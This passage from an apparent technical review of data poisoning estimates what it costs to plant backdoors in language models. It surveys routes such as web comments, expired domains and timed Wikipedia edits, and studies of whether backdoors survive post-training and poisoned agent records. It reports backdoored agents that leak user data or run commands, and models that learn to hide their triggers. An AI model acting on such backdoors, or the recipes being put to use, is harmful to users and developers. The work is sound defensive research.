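The total also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Graf and colleagues take the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but they used far more text in their own experiments, which shifted a base model's preference between companies. The lowest poison rate they tried was 0.001% of tokens. For their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and about 52 billion training tokens, that is roughly 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments in the final dataset. An attacker would have to post about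 260,000 comments for that many to reach the dataset. If the required amount grows with the dataset, the 13-billion-parameter model would need five times as many. The published evidence therefore supports an estimate of a few thousand comments for a simple backdoor only on favourable assumptions, and hundreds of thousands or more for a change of opinion.

Finally, all of these numbers come from one public data pipeline. A developer with a different crawler or stricter filters will have a different p. Stripping out comments during text extraction brings p close to zero for this route, but also discards a lot of genuine discussion. Developers can measure p by inserting harmless marked text into stored pages, running their own pipeline and counting how much of the text comes out. This takes few resources and would replace the least transferable parts of the HALFLIFE estimate.

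### Adverts and rewritten text

Anyone can buy space through an ad network, which places text on thousands of websites without each owner's approval, but that text may not reach training data. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in over a million ad slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves a page before running the scripts that fetch the adverts.

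Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held frames from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the host page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but a manual check found that none of it came from an advertiser. About two thirds was Google's automatic topic suggestions and the rest was stray code.

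P(captured) is therefore effectively zero for adverts of this kind, however many the attacker buys. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or adverts that a publisher places directly, which can appear in the page's own text. These are harder to use at scale because the publisher chooses or approves them.

Synthetic rewriting also blocks some poison. Many developers now use a language model to rephrase messy web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues inserted different kinds of poison into pages that had already passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

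| Type of poison | Pages tested | What survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, harmful content 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

If the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model trained only on rewritten text, the attacker would need about 530,000 comments, instead of 6,300, to get 250 gibberish documents into the training data. For documents containing false claims, the attacker would need only about 9,700 comments, because a good rewriting model preserves a passage's claims, including false ones.

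The row for harmful answers shows the hardest case for defenders. Rewriting usually removed the trigger, which should stop the backdoor from forming, but it left most of the harmful content in the data. The triggers in these tests were also meaningless strings, and one made of ordinary words would probably survive more often because a careful paraphrase preserves meaning. Rewriting also gives little protection if the developer trains on the original pages too.

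### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

An attacker who posts comments has to guess which pages a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already described two ways to avoid guessing.

One attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. Storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names on the list later expire. Anyone can then buy a lapsed domain and serve a different image from the old address. Every developer who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

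"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. That is around 40,000 images, at less than a fifth of a cent each. Across the ten datasets examined, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. The attacker can't change the captions, which limits what a model can learn from the images.

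The other attack, frontrunning, exploits scheduled copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will rarely appear in a copy. But Wikipedia copied articles in a documented order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to the minute when a given article would be copied. An edit made just beforehand stays in the copy even after editors remove it from the live site. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

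Graf and colleagues argue that such attacks reach only a small part of a modern dataset, since Wikipedia supplies few of its documents. That small share matters less if a backdoor needs only a few hundred documents. English Wikipedia has roughly 7 million articles, and 6.5% of them is about 450,000. Account blocks are more likely to limit the attacker than the number of articles is.

Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the main remedy they proposed, publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. The researchers also supplied a patch that let the most popular download tool make this check. The check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized, so the developer loses some good data.

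They notified Wikipedia of the weakness and recommended copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. A developer can also protect itself without relying on Wikipedia, by comparing an older copy with a newer one and dropping passages that editors have since removed.

The Wikipedia attack is more relevant to the 13-billion-parameter text model than split-view poisoning is. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change the text already in the archive. Split-view poisoning matters for developers who download fresh content from an old list of links, especially if they add images to the training data.

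### Text planted for chatbots to find

There are already public cases of chatbots repeating text that people planted online. In the clearest small example, a security engineer invented a champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!, registered a domain for $12 and made one edit to Wikipedia. Several chatbots then presented the champion as real, according to The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language* (2026). Despite the word "poison" in the headline, the chatbots' weights hadn't changed. They had found the claim by searching the web, and would presumably stop repeating it once it disappeared from the search results.

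The Pravda network, a much larger case, consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, used different prompts and chatbots and got much lower figures. In their tests, 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attribute these answers mostly to a lack of reliable pages on some topics, which leaves a search with little else to return.

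Influencing training data may be one of the Pravda network's aims, as some commentators have assumed, but NewsGuard's tests can't show whether it has succeeded. Seven of the ten chatbots tested cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests they found them through live search. If the network does affect training, defenders can filter it out more easily than scattered comments, because one blocklist entry removes an entire site.

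An evaluator can often tell whether a false claim came from search or from training by asking the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from search. If it remains, the evaluator can try an older version of the model, whose training data ended before anyone published the claim. If only the newer version repeats the claim, that is good evidence that it came from training data. It isn't good evidence of deliberate poisoning, because the training data may have included text by people who believed the claim or news coverage of the hoax.

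There is much less public evidence of deliberate attacks through training. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from a software security company, reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor stays hidden from people who don't know its trigger, which makes it harder to notice than a false claim in search results that anyone can see by asking the right question.

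Attackers also have practical reasons to target search rather than training data. A planted page can affect answers within days, and the attacker can check whether it worked and try again. An attacker who poisons a training set has to wait months for a new model and can't tell in the meantime whether the text got in. Someone who only wants chatbots to repeat a claim has little reason to wait. Poisoning training data is mainly useful for effects that have to last after the page is gone or work when the model isn't searching.

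### What the quoted prices pay for

Reports of cheap poisoning often give a price that covers only part of an attack. One of the lowest, $5, appears in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., Nature Medicine, 2025). Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, an open text dataset, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the models produce more harmful medical text, while their scores on standard medical benchmarks stayed about the same. In one test, this took 2,000 false articles about vaccines, and the $5 covered only generating them.

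Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles costing under $100. By the same arithmetic, attacking the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 5,200 articles and cost around $13. These figures assume that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which may be reasonable for false medical claims, but the experiment doesn't establish this. More importantly, the $5 covers only writing the articles. Alber and colleagues put them into the dataset themselves, so the price leaves out everything HALFLIFE is meant to measure.

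A widely reported experiment from July 2026 is even further from web poisoning. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that a security researcher had poisoned a model in about an hour for under $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep. The story comes from Paxton-Fear's own posts on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) links to them and describes them in the most detail.

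By that account, Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its coding style. The model kept to the new style even when told to go back to the old one. Paxton-Fear then used ten training examples to make it write code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model did this regularly, including on requests and in subject areas that the examples hadn't covered. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so it may be closer to a general change in how the model writes code.

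This was an attack on fine-tuning. Paxton-Fear chose the training data and ran the training, so no crawler or filter could exclude the poisoned text, and the inclusion probability was effectively 1. An attacker who did the same would still have to get other people to use the altered copy of the model. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones, but the news accounts give no figures for this, and it is not evidence about pretraining.

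| Source | Price | What it pays for | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | $5 | Writing 2,000 false articles | A way to get them into training data |
| The Register | $12 | Registering a domain | A chatbot that searches the web |
| Carlini and colleagues | $60 | Domains behind 0.01% of a dataset's images | A developer who downloads them without checking |
| Antipov, on Paxton-Fear | Under $100 | Altering a copy of an open model | Someone who uses that copy |

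None of these is the price of getting 250 documents into the 13-billion-parameter model. For the comment route, that price depends on the cost of getting one comment accepted on a real website, which Graf and colleagues couldn't measure without posting on live sites. At one cent each, 6,300 comments would cost $63. If each comment cost a dollar and the developer kept only 3% of its pool, the attack would cost about $220,000, over five times the estimated $40,000 cost of pretraining the model. Websites can push the cost towards the top of that range by checking accounts, and developers can do so by sampling or filtering more strictly, though defenders can't control what attackers pay for text.

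## Judging whether planted behaviour survives later training

The figure of 250 documents applies to a model at the end of pretraining, but almost nobody uses a model in that state. If post-training erases backdoors, an attacker needs many more poisoned documents, and the developer gets some protection without extra work. A defender therefore has to estimate persistence, or how well planted behaviour survives later training. Researchers have found some backdoors that disappeared after a short course of clean training and others that reached the finished agent almost intact.

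### The first persistence experiments

Concern about persistence dates mostly from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a Claude model to behave well unless a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave, for example by writing code with a security flaw. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors outlasted all of these methods. Souly and colleagues, however, say that persistence was stronger in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and that supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models.

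*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models stopped misbehaving on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the training had worked.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which a stranger who posts text on the web can't do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested an attack closer to what such a stranger could do. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then gave the models clean post-training, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation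 (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private text in a prompt | Yes | Leaks more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Measurable shift |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Does not persist |

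Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model, which is an easy standard to meet. The failed attack also had an effect. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given a harmful request with the trigger, it produced incoherent text, which is not a refusal but is of little use to an attacker.

The gibberish behaviour survived later training even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contain 420,000 tokens, so for this behaviour a finished model may need only two or three times as much poison as a base model. In the 13-billion-parameter example, 1 million tokens is about 600 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the poison's share of the training data matters rather than its amount, the attacker needs about 1,550 documents. On the favourable assumptions behind the earlier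 estimate of 6,300 comments, the attacker would need 15,000 to 39,000 comments, an increase too small to be reassuring.

### Where clean training wore the behaviour away

Souly and colleagues tested how continued pretraining on clean text affects a backdoor. They trained Pythia until the trigger almost always made it switch to German, then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They had only three such curves, so they drew no conclusion about which mixtures last longest.

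In a related run, researchers gave Pythia five batches of entirely poisoned data near the end of its pretraining, then let the original schedule finish on clean data. The backdoor weakened roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further reduction of the same size took more steps than the last. The model also quickly stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by chance.

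Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 cut attack success to below 30%, but not to zero. A similar treatment with 2,000 examples brought Pythia's rate almost to zero. The corrective examples worked without the trigger, which is encouraging, but the researchers knew what the bad behaviour looked like. A developer who doesn't know that a model has learned to switch languages has no reason to write German questions with English answers.

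Enough unrelated training data can also nearly eliminate planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced attack success to nearly zero. They caution that they did not test realistic post-training on any of their pretrained models.

Graf and colleagues tested whether their planted company preferences, which have no trigger, would last. They fine-tuned the poisoned models, which had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on clean safety and chat data. Persistence here is the share of the original shift that remains:

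Share kept = (poisoned − clean, after fine-tuning) / (poisoned − clean, before fine-tuning)

Each term is the percentage of comparisons in which a model preferred the attacker's company. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, which fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The 709-million-parameter model kept 4% and the largest kept 14%. The largest model kept somewhat more at lower poison rates (18% of its shift at 0.01% poison and 21% at 0.001%), but these are fractions of small shifts. Its remaining shift was between 2 and 3.3 points at every rate. Graf and colleagues scored each model on only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three company pairs, so differences of that size could easily be noise.

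*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) reports the most complete removal of a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted it during supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, and the resulting models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero in all four models they tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Clean DPO left no measurable backdoor even when they poisoned 4% of the refusals.

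### An agent that kept its backdoor

Hu and colleagues published the strongest evidence that planted behaviour survives later training in October 2026. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the open Qwen3 architecture, on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work, plus 15,000 on safety. They then applied DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

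Hu and colleagues tested two triggers that would make the agent run the command on the user's machine. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text of a kind already on the target's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to place anything after training. The table gives attack success at the end of the whole process, averaged over three training runs.

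| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

As before, a prompt succeeds in 32 tries if at least one of them produces the command. The 32-try success rate can't be calculated from the one-try rate. If every attempt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance, 44% of prompts would have succeeded. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have come mostly from a small group of prompts, on which the command appeared in roughly one attempt in six.

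The one-try rate is the better guide to an attacker who gets only a single chance, and 50.9% would still be an alarming result.

The backdoor barely weakened during later training. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, success in 32 tries was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate at the end of pretraining was lower, averaging 30.2% and ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model not yet knowing the chat format used in the test. The backdoor emerged once fine-tuning taught that format. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore find almost nothing and still release a badly compromised agent. The formula for the share kept is useless here because it would put persistence at over 300%.

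The form of the poison made a large difference. Some of it was imitation conversations that demonstrated the bad behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the rest was ordinary prose that stated the rule as if it were a fact. The largest model reached the 92.7% and 10.5% in the table with prose, but only 3.2% and 0.0% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a conversational habit, but don't correct something the model has learned as a fact and can apply in a new setting. The gap is much too large to ignore, although the comparison isn't perfectly even, because they generated the prose from a wider range of writing styles, which may have helped.

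### How many documents the agent backdoor needed

Hu and colleagues report most of their results as poison rates, but the document counts can be worked out from one of their extra runs. At a rate of 0.0005%, the poison was 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. A rate of 0.1% is 200 times higher, or roughly 500,000 documents. They wrote the prose by combining 20 broad domains, 500 topics in each domain and 50 styles, which gives the same total.

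With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. This came from a single training run, in which about 22 of 32,000 outputs contained the command. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But a run with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, which suggests that much of the difference between runs at such low rates is due to chance.

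The 250 figure therefore doesn't carry over to this behaviour. The shortness of the documents can't fully explain this, because 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught models to produce gibberish. With the more dangerous ordinary trigger, 250 documents had no effect on the largest model and 500,000 worked on nearly every prompt. Hu and colleagues tested nothing in between, so the threshold could be 5,000 or 200,000.

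The main experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of the data. All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 500,000 documents always made up 0.1% of the data. Some extra runs trained the smaller models on less data. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack's success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. If only the number mattered, these rates should be similar, and if the share mattered most, the smallest model should have the highest rate. Neither pattern appears, and with one run of each, the middle model's rate may have been high by chance.

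For the 13-billion-parameter model, the amount that worked so well would be 500,000 documents if the number of poisoned documents matters, or 1.3 million if their share of the training data does. If about one in 25 comments reaches the dataset, as estimated earlier, the attacker would have to post between 13 and 33 million comments, each about four times as long as those Graf and colleagues simulated. That looks impractical through comment sections, but these figures are based on an amount known to be enough, and a smaller amount might also work.

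### Backdoors in models that developers adapt

Many developers start from somebody else's model and train it further. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether this training removes a backdoor already in the model. They planted a backdoor in each of three open coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the code made the agent try to send a file of passwords to the attacker. Before any further training, the backdoor worked on every test prompt. They then trained the models on clean software-engineering tasks.

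| Model size | On arrival | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These are success rates for one try on each of 100 prompts, so one percentage point is one prompt. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, and an increase of six prompts may not repeat.

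They explain the effect of fine-tuning with a standard approximation. Suppose the backdoor loss is a number that is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants. After one small step of clean training:

Backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss, which describe how each loss changes as the weights change. Their product is negative if a step that helps the clean task hurts the backdoor, and close to zero if the step barely affects the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found a negative value in all three models as received, which fits the sharp drop during fine-tuning. But the approximation covers only one step, and the gradients change during training.

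Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because so little of it was used. It ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its learning rate was at most a hundredth as high. Hu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning only briefly, making ten passes over 200 tasks. Frontier developers now use far more reinforcement learning, and neither experiment shows what a long run would do to a backdoor.

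More fine-tuning helped little until the data changed. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same examples, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new examples reduced it to 2%. The new examples were failed attempts at tasks, while the original ones were successes, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, a developer who wants to weaken an inherited backdoor should probably try new data before more passes over the old data.

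### Poison at two stages of training

Sanderson and colleagues observed near-total removal of the planted behaviour, but this depended on clean preference data. They also tested an attack that poisons both training stages with the same trigger.

In one version of preference training, the developer trains a reward model on people's verdicts to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Sanderson and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in models trained this way. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data failed, because training with a clean reward model removed the backdoor. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data and nothing else also failed. The attack succeeded in the larger models when they did both, but it failed in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters, even when they poisoned 10% of the reward data.

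A likely reason is that reward training can only reinforce answers the model gives. A poisoned reward model would score a harmful answer highly, but a model that always refuses never produces one. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the model comply when the trigger is present, and training with the poisoned reward model then preserves that behaviour.

Poison in DPO data can work by itself, because the data already contains both answers and the model doesn't have to produce one first. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% success, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. When the fine-tuning data was poisoned too, 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs were enough for 100%. Sanderson and colleagues present this as a better use of the same total amount of poison, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so they can't be added to give a total number of examples.

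They conclude that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. Their three-stage experiment makes this doubtful, because poisoned reward training could not restore the backdoor when a clean DPO stage had followed the poisoned fine-tuning. In the two-stage attack, the backdoor may never have been dormant, since the poisoned rewards reinforced it from the first step.

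The main practical danger is a single attacker who can reach two datasets, such as a vendor that supplies both sample answers and preference labels. Two attackers with different triggers helped each other much less. With DPO, each trigger had some effect, and the later one dominated when both appeared. With a reward model, the earlier trigger had no measurable effect and the later one had very little. Buying the two datasets from unconnected suppliers makes the combined attack harder. A developer who tests each dataset separately could fail to detect either half of the attack.

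### Why the results differ

Backdoors seem to fade fastest when later training covers the same behaviour. Planted compliance with harmful requests disappeared in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues, where the clean data included many harmful requests with safe answers. The language switch faded after a few dozen examples of German questions with English answers. But ordinary post-training data contains nothing that trains a model not to produce gibberish after a rare string, or not to run one particular command. In Zhan and colleagues' formula, the clean updates would be largely unrelated to such a backdoor.

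*Sleeper Agents* is the main exception, because its safety training did target bad behaviour and still failed. This may be because the original backdoor was strong. Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs with a large amount of malicious data, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned examples. Zhan and colleagues compared backdoors of different strengths and found that the weakest kept 23% success after clean fine-tuning, while the strongest kept up to 95%.

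The stage at which the attacker plants the behaviour matters less by itself than it might seem. Poison in pretraining data has to survive more later stages than poison in preference data, but it can also be far more plentiful. Later training also varies in intensity. Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO at five times the learning rate that Hu and colleagues used, which could partly explain why the first group's training removed a backdoor and the second's barely affected it.

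The results on which form of poison lasts best look contradictory, but the two studies used very different plain text. Hu and colleagues found that plain prose lasted best. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the plainest text, which had no labels to mark who was speaking, left no effect after fine-tuning, while text with question-and-answer labels left a small one. Even that plainest text was a question followed by an answer, and it was extremely repetitive. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at a rate of 0.1% the largest model must have been trained on each one about 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues used around half a million different documents. A model trained repeatedly on the same 40 answers may learn the wording more than the claim, and fine-tuning may easily displace the wording. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the repetition.

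Of these factors, model size has the least clear effect. Persistence rose with size in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' agents, fell in Graf and colleagues' models and showed no trend in Zhan and colleagues'. Larger models may learn more from both the poison and the clean data, so that persistence depends on whether the two conflict. This is a guess, but it would fit a company preference that fades under ordinary chat training and a hidden command that doesn't. A defender of the 13-billion-parameter model shouldn't assume that its size makes planted behaviour more or less likely to survive.

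### Testing a pipeline for persistence

Because results depend so much on the details, a developer learns more from testing its own pipeline than from percentages reported by others. It can plant a harmless behaviour, as in the test suggested earlier for counting poisoned examples, then run its full post-training and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For example, creating an empty file with a particular name can stand in for running a dangerous command, and a preference between two invented companies can stand in for a shifted belief.

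The planted text should include both demonstrations and plain statements, in at least three amounts, because a test with demonstrations alone would have made Hu and colleagues' agent look nearly safe. If the developer is worried about web poisoning, the text should go into pretraining data, and the cleanest way to do this is to pretrain a small model from scratch. Resuming a larger model from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did, takes less compute but may produce a backdoor that fades at a different speed. The developer should also run one version with matching poison in the fine-tuning and preference data, since testing the two stages separately can miss an attack that needs both.

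Post-training then has to follow the real recipe, and the developer should measure the behaviour after every stage. Each measurement needs triggered, clean and near-miss prompts, plus a clean model that has gone through the same training. A single run isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs. In Hu and colleagues' three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the final results ranged from 24% to 84%.

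The more prompts a developer tests, the rarer the surviving behaviour they can detect. If a model shows no planted behaviour in N independent tries, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A hundred tries without the behaviour rule out only rates above 3%. To rule out the 0.07% per try that remained in Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, the developer would need about 4,300 tries. Each try should use a different prompt, because the behaviour tends to appear mostly on a few prompts, and repeating a single prompt could miss it entirely.

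The cost is modest for a company that trains its own models. Hu and colleagues' largest model took about 1,700 GPU-hours to pretrain and about 100 to post-train. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, one complete run would cost around $5,500. Once the developer has a set of poisoned base models, it can test each new post-training recipe on them for about $300 a run.

If the planted behaviour survives, the developer should treat post-training as no defence against that kind of attack and use the smallest amount that survived as its estimate of n. If the behaviour disappears, the developer can raise that estimate, but only for that behaviour and that recipe. The developer should be much more cautious about models from outside suppliers. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker who prepared a model before releasing it could raise attack success after clean post-training from 20% to 76%, so a recipe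 that removes ordinary backdoors may still leave one designed to survive it.

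## Checking fine-tuning data, agent records and retrieval stores

A contractor who writes sample answers for a developer doesn't have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. If the developer accepts the work, it is almost certain to enter the training data, whereas only about one in 25 comments posted on the web reaches a pretraining dataset. Each sample answer also has more influence than a pretraining document. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning, and little training follows that could gradually remove the behaviour.

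The defender also benefits, because fewer people can write to these collections and a person can read a useful part of them. If 200 of 4,000 training examples are poisoned, someone who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents to have the same chance of seeing one of 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of the 13-billion-parameter model.

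### Who can write to each collection

Contractors have the most direct access. Smith (2025) reports that Meta hires contract workers through two outside platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, to review users' conversations with its chatbots. The developer has to trust the platform to know who these people are, and controls can be poor. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, which owns Outlier, kept training materials for those three companies in online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. If such files include instructions to labellers, one edit could affect thousands of labels, though the leak doesn't show that an outsider could have changed the training data itself.

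The owner of a public fine-tuning dataset, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can change any example in it. Users have less control because they don't usually write the answers, but they can influence a model through their requests and ratings if the developer trains on them. A vendor that supplies both sample answers and preference labels can attack two training stages.

Hu and colleagues distinguish attacks that need only the web from attacks that need access to the developer's pipeline. This distinction is less clear for agents, because developers often collect training data by letting an agent browse websites. Whoever runs those sites can then affect post-training without inside access.

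### Agents that learn from poisoned records

A common way to teach an agent is to fine-tune it on records of another agent's work, which list what that agent saw and did at each step. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to plant a backdoor that leaks users' data:

- The attacker poses as a data supplier and delivers some records in which the agent meets a trigger and then leaks data.
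- The attacker controls a website or tool that a capable "teacher" agent uses while collecting records. Hidden instructions make the teacher leak data, and its mistake becomes a training example for a smaller agent.
- The attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean records.

The researchers tested small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in two environments. In τ-Bench, the agent serves retail or airline customers by calling software tools, and the planted action sent a customer's details to an outside server. In WebArena, the agent operates websites, and the planted action sent the user's goal to an outside address.

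| Route | Test and model size | Poisoned share of records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied records | τ-Bench, 3 billion | 5% | 47% |
| Supplied records | τ-Bench, 7 billion | 5% | 99.7% |
| Compromised tool | τ-Bench, 7 billion | 5% | 100% |
| Compromised web pages | WebArena, 8 billion | 2.3% | 92% |
| Backdoored model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench, 3 billion | 50% before, none after | Over 90% |
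| Backdoored model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena, 8 billion | 50% before, none after | Nearly 100% |

The τ-Bench dataset had about 4,000 clean records, so 5% means roughly 200 poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues' main result is over 80% success from poisoning 2% of records, which would be about 80 in a dataset of that size. The earlier estimate of about 1,000 examples for hidden tool calls is therefore too high for some agents. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one record covers a whole conversation and the τ-Bench models trained on each record five times. But an attacker planting an agent backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model through web comments might have to post over 13 million of them. Poisoning a few hundred records through a data supplier seems much more practical.

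The backdoor also spread to another kind of task. After training on retail records, 5% of them poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data on 82% of triggered airline tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter agent did so on only 1%. A developer who finds suspicious records about one kind of work should therefore test the agent on other kinds too.

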